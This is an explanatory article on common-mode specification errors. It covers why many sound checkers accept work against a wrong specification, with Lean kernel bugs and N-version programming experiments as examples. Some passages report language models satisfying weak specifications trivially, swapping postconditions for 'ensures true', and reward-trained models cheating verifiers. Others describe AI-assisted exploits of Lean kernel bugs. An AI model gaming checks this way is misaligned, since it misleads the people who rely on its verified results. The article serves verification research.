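# Common-mode specification error: when sound checkers agree on a wrong specification

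## What does a checker certify, and what does it leave out?

A common-mode specification error is a mistake in a written standard that every check against that standard inherits. People usually check a program, a proof or an exam answer by comparing it with something written down, such as a set of tests, a formal statement or a marking scheme. They often repeat the check with different tools and reviewers, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If the written standard differs from what they wanted, every check can work correctly and still pass the same wrong piece of work. The problem is much older than AI, but Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that AI has made it more pressing, because developers now accept generated code with little or no review. This leaves formal specifications as the only safeguard that can keep up with the volume.

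Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, but writes down only one requirement, that the output be in ascending order. A programmer delivers a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list, which counts as ascending because it has no two elements out of order. The program passes a test suite that checks the order of its output on a thousand lists. A machine-checked proof that the output is always ascending also succeeds. A reviewer who checks the code against only the written requirement has to agree that the program meets it. The specification is missing a second requirement, that the output contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. With both requirements, every input has exactly one acceptable output.

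In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that the programs meet them. One specification, taken from an older benchmark, was meant to require sorting a list and removing duplicates, so that 5, 3, 5, 2 would become 2, 3, 5. It required the output to be in order, and it required that a number belong to the output exactly when it belongs to the input and occurs once in the output. The second condition does not require the program to keep any number from the input. If the program drops a number, that number occurs zero times in the output, so both sides of "exactly when" are false and the condition holds. A model wrote a program that returns the empty list and proved that it satisfied the specification, and the proof checker accepted the proof. Any ordered selection of distinct elements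 from the input would also have passed.

### Intention, specification and artefact

The *intention* is what the people concerned want to be true of the work, whether or not anyone has written it down. In the example, they want a program that sorts. The *specification* is the written target that checkers use, which here is the sentence about ascending order. A *specification error* is any difference between the specification and the intention. The *artefact* is the thing being checked, such as a program, a proof or an answer. A *checker* is any procedure or person that accepts or rejects an artefact by comparing it with a specification.

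Let S be the set of artefacts that satisfy the specification, and A the set that a particular checker accepts. A *sound checker* accepts only artefacts that satisfy the specification, so A ⊆ S. A *complete checker* accepts every artefact that satisfies the specification, so S ⊆ A. Neither definition involves W, the set of artefacts that meet the intention.

Real checkers fall short of these ideals in different ways. A test suite examines finitely many inputs, so a program that handles the thousand test lists correctly and scrambles every other list will pass. The suite is therefore unsound for a requirement about all lists. A proof covers all inputs, so proof checking is sound if the checker has no bugs, but it is incomplete as a test of programs because a program may satisfy its specification without anyone having found the proof. Neither shortcoming explains why the empty-list program is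 accepted. That program belongs to S, so a checker that was both sound and complete would have to accept it.

A specification is *too weak* if it admits artefacts that fail the intention, so that S contains something outside W. It is *too strict* if it excludes artefacts that meet the intention, so that W contains something outside S. The one-clause sorting requirement is too weak. The two-clause version becomes too strict if it also requires each number to be larger than the one before it. A correct program given 2, 1, 2 returns 1, 2, 2, and a sound checker has to reject that program. A specification that requires strict increase but has no clause about elements is both too weak and too strict, because it accepts the program that returns nothing and rejects every correct sorting program.

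People tend to notice that a specification is too strict when correct code fails to verify. The blog post *Why Does a Valid Proof Tell You Nothing* gives the example of an absolute-value function whose result must be greater than zero. The correct result for 0 is 0, so the proof fails, and the programmer may spend hours looking for a bug in correct code. When a specification is too weak, the checker reports success, and nobody has a reason to look further. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak, though this figure is imprecise because they sampled only five solutions for each language and source.

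Specifications for programs often come as a *contract* in two parts. The *precondition* states what the program may assume about its input, and the *postcondition* states what it must deliver. Errors in the two parts are easy to confuse. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a contract that a language model wrote for a small Java function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves every other character unchanged. The precondition covers only characters between "A" and "z" in the computer's ordering, so the contract doesn't specify what happens to digits. The postcondition covers only lowercase letters and requires only that the result be some capital letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into Q would satisfy it. The verification tool reported no errors. The repair is to loosen the precondition and tighten the postcondition. Although these are opposite edits, both shrink the set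 of programs that pass.

A program can be correct even when its specification is weak. In *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competitive-programming problems, the model Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. It wrote a correct search program but proved only that the answer has two entries. The program passed every functional test, and the verifier accepted the proof. But the proof gave no evidence that the program was correct, because a program that returned two arbitrary numbers would also have satisfied the specification.

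Writers in this field also apply "sound" and "complete" to specifications, but they disagree about what each word means. For Lahiri, a sound specification rejects no valid implementation and a complete one rejects the incorrect ones. *VerusEval* (2026) reverses these meanings. The terms "too weak" and "too strict" avoid this confusion and leave "sound" and "complete" to describe checkers.

Engineers call checking an artefact against its specification *verification*, and checking the specification against the intention *validation*. NASA's question for verification is "Was the end product realized right?" and for validation, "Was the right end product realized?" NASA tells its engineers to keep validating throughout a project, using models and other intermediate products, while changing direction is still cheap. Every check on the empty-list program was verification.

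Validation is harder to mechanise because it compares the specification with what the user wants, which is usually not written down. Lahiri says the user is a specification's only *oracle*, the term for whatever decides whether a result is right. Even careful reading does not always catch a wrong specification. Lahiri describes a contract that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required everything in the output to appear in both inputs and forbade repeats, but it did not require the common elements to appear in the output, so the empty list always satisfies it.

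### What Lean's kernel certifies

The strictest checkers in wide use are proof assistants, programs in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check each step. One of them, Lean, is also a programming language, so it can hold both a program and a proof about it. A Lean theorem consists of a *theorem statement*, which is a formal sentence, and a proof, which is an argument for that sentence. Authors usually build the proof with tactics, which are commands that search for steps or assemble them. Lean turns the result into a fully explicit proof, and the *kernel*, a small program at the centre of the system, checks that proof. Most mathematics in Lean draws on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems. An author can write the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will give a warning and continue.

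In Lean the faulty sorting example takes a few lines:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ascending (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort xs) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a program that always returns the empty list. The theorem is that, for every list of natural numbers `xs`, each element of `sort xs` is at most as large as those after it. The last line is the entire proof, which cites the fact that an empty list is in order. The kernel correctly accepts this proof. *Week 9*, a chapter of course notes on programming in Lean, requires a correct sort to meet this condition and a second one, that `sort xs` is a rearrangement of `xs`. No proof of the second condition exists for the program above, because the empty list is not a rearrangement of a list with one element.

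The kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, given the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and in everything it imports. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, notes that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement."

Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark beside a proved theorem even if an earlier theorem it relies on contains a `sorry`. To find out, the user has to ask Lean to print the axioms behind the theorem. Three standard axioms are harmless. A `sorry` anywhere in the chain appears as an additional axiom. If an author has added any other axiom, the theorem is only as trustworthy as that axiom. Definitions carry the same kind of risk. If a library defined "ascending" wrongly, the theorem's statement would look right but mean something else.

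Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, call the kernel a "trust boundary". They trace the path from a problem in ordinary mathematical language to its Lean translation, then to a proof and a published score. The kernel gives certainty at one point on that path, and people have to establish everything else by other means. A *misformalization*, a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one, arises earlier, in the translation.

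### Three faults that look alike

*Common-mode failure* is the failure of several redundant parts together from one shared cause. Suppose a building has two fire pumps so that one can break down without harm. If both draw power from the same cable, a cut in the cable stops both. The second pump protects against a worn bearing or a blocked valve in the first, but not against a fault in anything they share. Adding a third pump of a different make to the same cable would not help if the cable were cut.

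An error in a specification affects every checker that relies on it, though the specification is not the only thing checkers can share. The Lean Language Reference recommends running a possibly deceptive proof through several independently written kernels. It lists assumptions that remain even then, including that no single bug affects all the kernels and that the theorem statement contains no error. A bug in all the kernels would be a common-mode failure in the checkers, and an error in the theorem statement would be one in the specification.

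Work that has passed its checks may be wrong because the checker is faulty, the specification is wrong, or someone replaced the right specification with another before the check. The report of success looks the same in each case.

Faults in checkers are rare in a system like Lean, but they occur. On July 25, 2026, according to skybrian's excerpt in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The file, which he had produced with AI assistance, contained no `sorry`, but the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows, and Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that nanoda,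 an independent kernel written in Rust, did not have this bug. Nanoda had a different bug, however, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Independent checkers are the right defence against this kind of fault because an honest mistake is unlikely to hit the same flaw in two of them, but they are a weaker defence against an adversary who looks for a flaw in each.

When the specification is wrong, by contrast, the checker doesn't need fixing. Lean worked correctly when it accepted the empty list for the sort-and-deduplicate task, and a bug-free kernel would have accepted it too.

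Tampering can undermine a good specification. A model that cannot prove the required postcondition may replace it with `ensures true`, a condition that every program meets, and prove that instead. Bursuc and colleagues screened submissions for this and could also block models from editing the specification. They also anticipated that a model might open a comment before the specification and close it afterwards, so that the verifier would skip the specification, but no model tried this. For *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), at least two of the researchers independently compared each file they had given a model with the file it returned, to check whether the model had changed the conditions and proved a different, possibly trivial property.

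Lean's comparator tool serves the same purpose. The person setting the task writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and comparator checks that the submitted theorem matches it exactly, including every definition it uses. If the trusted file contains only the clause about ascending order, comparator compares the submitted statement with that clause alone.

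## Why can more sound checkers not reveal a wrong specification?

Comparator stops an untrusted author from swapping the specification by holding every submission to the same trusted file. Someone who still doubts the result might run the proof through a second kernel and a third, or bring in a reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier reports. If the trusted file lacks a clause, none of them will reveal it, provided that four things hold:

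- Every checker is sound and complete for the specification S.
- Every checker receives the same S.
- No checker has any access to the intention except through S.
- The artefact satisfies S but fails the intention.

A complete checker accepts everything that satisfies S. The artefact satisfies S, so every checker accepts it.

The same reasoning applies to every other artefact. A checker that is both sound and complete accepts exactly the artefacts in S. Two such checkers may differ in author, programming language, method, speed and the wording of their reports, but they give the same verdict on every artefact. Because their verdicts are always identical, running a hundred of them gives no more information about an artefact than running one.

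More checkers cannot reveal a wrong specification mainly because complete checkers all accept any work that satisfies S. Soundness adds that they also agree about what to reject. While the checkers are sound and complete, the condition about access to the intention changes nothing, because a verdict that always matches S cannot depend on any other information. The condition matters once a checker may reject work that satisfies S.

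The argument also runs in the other direction: if S is too strict, every sound checker rejects the same correct work.

When two checkers disagree about the same artefact and the same S, at least one of them is unsound or incomplete, so their disagreement is evidence about the checkers. Lean (2026) gives this as a reason to have many kernels, since a disagreement between two of them can expose a bug that neither would catch alone. These are bugs in the kernels, however, and a missing clause in a theorem statement does not cause the kernels to disagree.

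### When a checker rejects valid work

No real checker is complete. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares proof checkers for Lean, runs them all on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, in languages that included Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. One of the valid proofs, "navier-stokes-euler", is 1.5 gigabytes. The official kernel accepted it after about eleven minutes. Six entries declined to check it, two ran out of time, and one, lean4lean, rejected it. Lean4lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the collection, but also seven of the 150 valid ones.

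If the checkers are sound but incomplete, one of them may reject a wrong artefact. But it will do so because the file is too large, it uses a feature the checker doesn't support, or the search for a proof ran out of time. A checker can reject a correct artefact for the same reasons.

Incompleteness can even favour the wrong program. A tool that searches for proofs under a time limit is more likely to certify the program that returns an empty list than one that really sorts. The proof that an empty list is in order took one line, but a proof that a sorting program orders its output has to account for every step of the program.

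### How much unanimous acceptance is worth

Checkers also make mistakes, and extra checkers do help against those. A little probability shows how far the help goes.

Take an artefact that fails the intention. Let s be the chance that it satisfies S anyway, and let e be the chance that a fallible checker accepts an artefact that violates S. Suppose that the checkers make such mistakes independently of one another, and that they accept everything that does satisfy S. The wrong artefact can get past n checkers in two ways. With probability s it satisfies S, and all of them accept it correctly. With probability 1 − s it violates S, and all of them accept it only if all n make a mistake, which has probability eⁿ. Adding the two gives

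P(all n accept | the artefact fails the intention) = s + (1 − s)eⁿ.

With s = 0.05 and e = 0.1, a single checker accepts wrong work with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. A second checker lowers this to 0.0595 and a third to about 0.051. More checkers barely reduce it further, because only eⁿ depends on the number of checkers, and as eⁿ shrinks the probability approaches 0.05 from above.

The same floor limits how much acceptance can raise the odds that an artefact is correct. These odds are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the artefact is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the artefact is wrong. For unanimous acceptance, the first probability is at most 1 and the second is at least s, so the odds can grow by a factor of at most 1/s, which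 is 20 here. The last column of the table starts from even odds and assumes that the checkers always accept correct work.

| Checkers | Chance that all accept wrong work | Factor on the odds | Chance that accepted work is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 6.9 | 87.3% |
| 2 | 0.0595 | 16.8 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 0.051 | 19.6 | 95.2% |
| No limit | 0.05 | 20 | 95.2% |

A factor of 20 is enough to trust a routine program by a competent author, but not enough to trust an unlikely claim. If a stranger's solution to a famous problem starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, acceptance by any number of these checkers raises that chance to only about 2%.

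Improving the specification changes the limit. If a better S halved s to 0.025, three checkers would pass wrong work with probability 0.026, and the largest possible factor would be 40. Adding a fourth checker without changing S lowers the probability only from 0.05095 to about 0.0501.

Incomplete checkers make the result look better than it is. Suppose each checker also fails to accept one in five artefacts that satisfy S, regardless of whether they meet the intention. Three checkers now pass wrong work with probability 0.027, well under the supposed floor of 0.05. But they also pass correct work only 51% of the time, since 0.8³ = 0.512. The factor on the odds is 0.512 divided by 0.02655, or 19.3, slightly worse than before. The cap of 1/s still holds because the checkers are equally likely to fail on right and wrong work that satisfies S. If correct programs are harder to verify than wrong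 ones, the factor is lower still. It could exceed 1/s only if, among the artefacts that satisfy S, the checkers failed more often on those that miss the intention. Checkers that see nothing but S would do that only by luck.

The value of s is hard to determine, and no checker reports it. It differs from the share of specifications that are wrong, such as the 9% that Bursuc and colleagues judged too weak, because most wrong programs may still violate a weak specification. It also depends on where the artefacts come from. A programmer who makes a mistake while trying to sort a list will usually produce output that is visibly out of order, whereas someone who wants only to satisfy the ascending-order clause may well submit a program that returns the empty list.

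### Checkers that know more than the specification

The condition that checkers reach the intention only through S fits a kernel much better than it fits a mathematician. In July 2025 a visitor to Lean's online forum asked about a file that somebody had posted as a proof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.

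*Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof* (Sweeney, 2025) started a short discussion. Within five minutes, Michael Rothgang objected that a proof of only 140 lines felt impossible. A minute later, Aaron Liu pointed out that the statement did not exclude zero. Half of zero is zero, so a sequence that starts there never reaches 1, and the statement is false. Others then found that the file didn't compile, and Rothgang counted 32 errors after its imports were repaired.

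Rothgang's objection rested on the problem's reputation. Mathematicians have worked on it for decades, so any 140-line proof is suspicious. Liu knew what the conjecture is and saw that the formal statement differed from it. Both were comparing S with an intention they already knew, not the proof with S, so they were doing validation even though the task was supposedly to check a proof. A language model can do the same if its training has taught it what the Collatz conjecture is.

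In this case the misspecified statement was false, so a sound kernel would have rejected any attempted proof. An error that made the statement easy to prove would be more dangerous. For instance, the specification might cover only powers of two, which reach 1 by halving alone. A kernel would accept a proof of that, and only a reader who knew the conjecture would notice the error.

A surprisingly short proof suggests that something is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the fault is in the statement, the proof or the checker. A few famous problems also do have short solutions. For an ordinary function in a company's accounting software, nobody knows how long the proof should be.

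Outside knowledge lowers s in the formula. A reviewer who spots half of the wrong artefacts that satisfy S, and never objects to correct ones, raises the cap on the odds from 20 to 40. A second reviewer raises it further only by spotting wrong artefacts that the first missed. Ten reviewers who learned the same textbook definition may all overlook the same exception. A reviewer asked only whether a proof establishes a theorem may never check whether that theorem is the Collatz conjecture, which is the question that tests S.

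The requirement that all checkers receive the same S can also fail harmfully. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line Lean file that redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which under the redefinition means 1 × 0 = 0 and is true. Lean's build command and a separate tool that replays proofs through the kernel both accepted the file, and the listing of axioms showed nothing unusual. Lean printed the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0, so the human reader and the kernel had received different specifications that looked identical on the screen.

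Rute proposed comparing each submitted theorem with a reference statement that someone else had written, which comparator now does. He added that the comparison is useful only if the reference is correct. He wanted someone to write the reference independently of the solution, test it extensively and, ideally, inspect it by hand in its fully expanded form.

### The Collatz "disproof" and what independence means

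A year later, another Collatz file exposed a fault that different checkers can address. Ramana Kumar's "disproof" of July 2026 passed both the official Lean kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda. Leonardo de Moura, who leads Lean's development, wrote a postmortem of bug 14576, and the passages skybrian excerpted explain how the file passed both.

Lean lets users define new types of data by listing the ways to build them. Sometimes the new type appears inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of trees. To process such a *nested* definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type and checks that. If the containing type had a parameter that none of its fields mentioned, the auxiliary type left out whatever the user had supplied for that parameter, so the kernel never checked it. A user could put an ill-formed expression there and then prove a contradiction.

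Nanoda did examine that spot, but the week-old version had an unrelated flaw. It did not check the structure name in a projection, an expression that extracts one field from a structure. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which turns the bug into a test for other checkers, describes the hidden expression as a projection for one structure applied to a value of another. Old nanoda would therefore accept the expression that the official kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda flaw, and nanoda's author had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean bug.

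De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel "still works", since it took two distinct bugs in two programs to defeat the check, but that users need current versions of both. The term eⁿ in the formula relies on the stronger assumption that one checker's mistake about an artefact makes another's no more likely. The two bugs had unrelated origins, as one programmer had forgotten a check in C++ and another had forgotten a different check in Rust. But the two acceptances were not independent events, because Kumar's file was built to trigger both bugs.

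Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one in a million of the invalid proofs that people write by accident. If their bugs are unrelated, both will accept about one in a trillion of these proofs. This calculation doesn't apply to an author who deliberately looks for an invalid proof that both kernels accept. That author succeeds if such a proof exists and they can find it. Each further kernel still makes the task harder, because the proof must exploit a bug in every kernel at once, but we can no longer calculate how much harder by multiplying error rates.

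De Moura also reported that Kumar and Joachim Breitner disagreed about why the two bugs surfaced within a week of each other. Kumar, who had used AI assistance, thought it was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs. If Breitner is right, the same tools will keep finding flaws in several kernels at about the same time, and an attacker who collects them before the developers do will have more flaws to combine.

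Programs can also share a bug because one is based on another. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its treatment of these definitions was ported from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as not really an independent implementation. Its value is in the effort to prove mathematically that a Lean kernel is correct. *Lean4Lean (2024)* had already found one soundness bug this way, which the developers fixed.

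Separate authorship doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. Six of the Arena's 36 entries accepted the same invalid proof from its collection, though those six were written in five programming languages. Some of the six are evidently related, such as nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran, so there were fewer than six separate failures, and counting programs overstates how many independent checks a user has.

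A shared flaw adds a second floor. Let d be the chance that a flaw common to all the checkers makes every one of them accept a given violation of S. As n grows, the chance that all accept wrong work now approaches s + (1 − s)d. With s = 0.05 and d = 0.01, this limit is 0.0595, the same figure that two fully independent checkers reached in the table, so any number of checkers with this shared flaw will do no better than those two. Adding a checker without the flaw removes d but leaves s unchanged.

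### What the other Lean bugs add

The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. Three days before Kumar published his file, Lean (2026) had released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect people who used comparator. Lean's (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0, published on August 10, list five soundness fixes, including those for Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug. Two of the five bugs affected comparator users who did not also run an external checker such as nanoda. People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a blog post about the Collatz affair.

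A later bug shows different kernels working as intended. Lean's kernel often checks whether two expressions are equal by definition, and its test sometimes fails to confirm an equality that holds. It may therefore confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored expressions it had found equal in groups, which could make it treat A and C as equal. Whether this happened depended on incidental features of the surrounding expression. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a file in which the same comparison succeeded at one stage of processing a definition and failed at the next. The mismatch led to a proof of a contradiction.

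Four versions of the official kernel accepted that file, but nanoda rejected it. Running several releases of the same program would therefore have given no protection. An OpenAI agent later built two more exploits from the same issue, and according to Lean, nanoda caught both. The disagreement between the checkers pointed to a bug, which the developers fixed.

But sometimes a false result depends on something that all the kernels receive along with the statement. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed a few lines of Lean that "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, with the editor's blue check marks. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the trick uses a function that extracts part of a string. When asked for a part at an extremely distant position, the function returns an empty string by its logical definition, but its compiled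 version returned the whole string. The command `native_decide` lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. Together the two results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

The kernel had no bug in this case. `native_decide` records the result of the compiled code as an extra axiom, and the kernel accepts axioms without proof. A second kernel that allowed the same false axiom would also accept the proof. Printing the axioms that the theorem depends on reveals the extra one. A missing clause in a theorem statement is harder to find because Lean has no command that lists missing requirements.

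### A wager on expert review

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) describes a $256 bet between Max and Thomas, who both work on formal methods, about how long a flawed proof could survive if experts also examined it. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it on the community's forum but take 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong specification.

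Max expects this to happen because developers now train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained on rewards learn to cheat. Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that manipulate Lean code, agrees that models will try, but doubts they will fool people who have so many ways to inspect a file. His best evidence is the Collatz "disproof". When its malformed definition is written as ordinary source code instead of being sent directly to the kernel, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Displaying the definition in the editor causes another error. Thomas argues that an exploit that fools the kernel must also look normal under every other form of inspection, and that such tricks tend to be brittle. He also hopes that the growing number of kernels will make it impractical to fool all of them with one file.

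These are good reasons to expect that people will catch a bug in Lean. They are weaker reasons to expect that people will catch a wrong specification, and Thomas acknowledges that his analysis of errors in the trusted statement is limited. His probes look for something malformed, but the theorem that the empty-list program returns its output in ascending order is well formed. It would display properly, survive being written out again as source code, and pass any number of correct kernels. Max could win the bet with a theorem like that without finding a bug in Lean.

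## Does it help to write several programs, or several specifications?

Running more kernels on a file cannot reveal a missing clause in its theorem statement, because they all check the same statement. Engineers who build flight controls and reactor protection systems have tried writing several programs instead of running several checkers. In *N-version programming*, which Algirdas Avizienis and a colleague at UCLA proposed in the late 1970s, several teams independently write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on every input, and a *voter* passes on the most common answer, so if one team forgets a case, the others outvote it.

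Developers write several versions of a program in the hope that several mediocre versions will together work as well as one excellent program. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) gives the example of a safety system that works as long as any one of its three versions works. It takes little effort to show that a version fails on at most one demand in a hundred. If the three fail independently, they all fail on at most one demand in a million, which would take a great deal of effort to show for a single program.

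### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of that independence. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same short specification of a missile-defence routine. The program receives a set of radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Its full output is 241 true-or-false values. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out a mistake several students had made. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs.

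The programs were individually good. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that six never failed and that the average failure rate was 0.0007. But the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the blog Shape of Code. They did so on 1,255, about a hundred standard deviations more.

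Voting still helped. Groups of three versions failed at an average rate of 0.00004, roughly a seventeenth of the rate for one version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0000015.

AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, have made extra versions easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the entry tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with a predicted 115.

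Most of the faulty programs shared one mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), which lie almost on a line, the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05, but a circle of radius 1 contains them. The mistake appeared in programs written in Pascal, Python and Rust, and by agents from several companies.

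Voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. The other 5,452 trios must have averaged about 416 failures each, and none failed more than 419 times. So almost every trio that failed did so on nearly the same number of inputs, as one would expect if two of its three members had made the same mistake. Voting removed the failures caused by isolated mistakes, including those of a program that failed 10,469 times, but not the failures caused by the shared mistake.

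### What counted as a failure

In both experiments, a program failed a test if any of its 241 values differed from those of a reference program that implemented the same specification. If the specification had stated the wrong radius for one of the circles, the reference program and every version that followed the specification would have used that radius. The experimenters would then have recorded a million successes for a program that launched interceptors at the wrong time. Ron and colleagues acknowledge that they studied faults relative to a fixed specification and reference.

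When a specification is ambiguous, the reference also determines which reading counts as correct. The specification left unclear whether programs should test an angle directly or test its complement. The two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to compare numbers with a tolerance, and in borderline cases the readings gave different answers. Some programs written with a Gemini model did not use the reference's reading, so the experiment counted them as wrong.

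*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a case in which the standard of correctness was wrong. In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a protection system for a nuclear reactor and corrected their programs until they considered them perfect. When researchers later reran the project and compared new versions with these "perfect" programs, they found a fault that the originals shared, which came from an incorrect acceptance test.

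Knight and Leveson had reason to think their specification was sound. According to Bishop, it had passed a careful independent review and built on an earlier experiment with the same problem, so it is less likely to explain the 1,255 coincidences. The experiment is therefore evidence about programmers who make the same mistake with a good specification, and does not measure how often specifications are wrong.

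### The dispute over method

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming as they practised it. Knight and Leveson quote them as complaining of a "casual programming process", classroom programmers and only 200 acceptance tests. They also pointed to their own flight-control experiment at UCLA, where paid pairs of programmers wrote six programs from a 64-page specification under a strict protocol. Of the 82 faults removed from these programs before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

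Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were only an entry condition, and that the students had tested their own programs beforehand. Some of the programmers worked 3,000 miles apart, and every correlated failure involved versions from both universities. The UCLA result was a count of identical faults in the code, not of failures on the same input. Unrelated mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input, as happened repeatedly in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The longer UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which left the teams less room to differ.

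Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence. A NASA study of 20 programs, which Kelly worked on, reached the same conclusion, as did the repeat with coding agents. But Knight and Leveson's critics were right that the process matters. Bishop reports that a later flight-control experiment used a stricter process, and 11 of its 12 versions had no known faults after two rounds of acceptance tests.

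Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson should not have counted every case in which a majority failed, because a vote produces a wrong answer only if the failing versions make similar errors. They replied that a system has also failed if it gives no result when one is needed. But the difference matters to an operator, because disagreement is at least a warning. If the versions all follow a wrong specification, the vote is unanimous and there is no warning.

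Using several teams can still reveal a poor specification before the programs go into use. In PODS, every fault came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of the faults occurred in only one version because the teams had filled the gaps differently, and comparing the outputs exposed them. Two occurred in two versions. In KFK, another reactor experiment, researchers found 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. Acceptance tests caught 84 of the 92 other faults but only two of the 12 from the specification.

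In both projects the specification was incomplete or unclear, so people could read it in different ways. They would all read a clear but wrong sentence the same way, so comparing their readings would not expose the error.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), published a year before Knight and Leveson's full results, explained why even perfectly isolated teams should not be expected to fail independently. Suppose that, of all the programmers who might be given the job, a proportion q(x) would write a program that fails on input x. If two programmers are chosen at random from the whole group and work separately, the probability that both programs fail on x is q(x)². Averaged over the inputs that arise in use, this probability is E[q²].

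The variance of q is by definition E[q²] − E[q]², so

P(both fail) = E[q]² + Var(q).

E[q] is the average failure rate of one version, and E[q]² is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The actual rate is higher by the variance of q, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Real inputs vary in difficulty. For example, far more programmers make mistakes with three points nearly on a line than with three points that form a clear triangle. Versions therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their teams had different teachers and never communicated.

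Suppose that 1% of inputs are tricky, that a tenth of programmers get each of these wrong, and that nobody fails on the rest. One version then fails on one input in 1,000. If versions failed independently, two would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on one input in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001), a hundred times as often.

A majority vote among enough versions will almost always be right on an input x if fewer than half of programmers fail on it (q(x) < 1/2), and almost always wrong if more than half do. Eckhardt and Lee show that as the number of versions grows, the system's failure rate approaches the share of inputs with q above one half, plus half the share with q exactly one half.

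Now let q measure failure against the intention, and suppose the specification demands a wrong output on a share b of inputs. Everyone who implements it correctly fails there, so q = 1 on those inputs. Any vote then fails with probability

b + (1 − b) × (the failure rate of the vote on the other inputs),

which can never be less than b. This has the same form as the floor for additional checkers, with inputs in place of artefacts.

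The table keeps the tricky inputs from the example and adds a specification that is wrong on 0.05% of inputs, none of them tricky. The middle column shows what an experimenter would measure with a reference program written from that specification, and the last column shows what users would experience.

| Versions in the vote | Failures against the specification, per million inputs | Failures against the intention, per million inputs |
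|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 280 | 780 |
| 5 | 86 | 586 |
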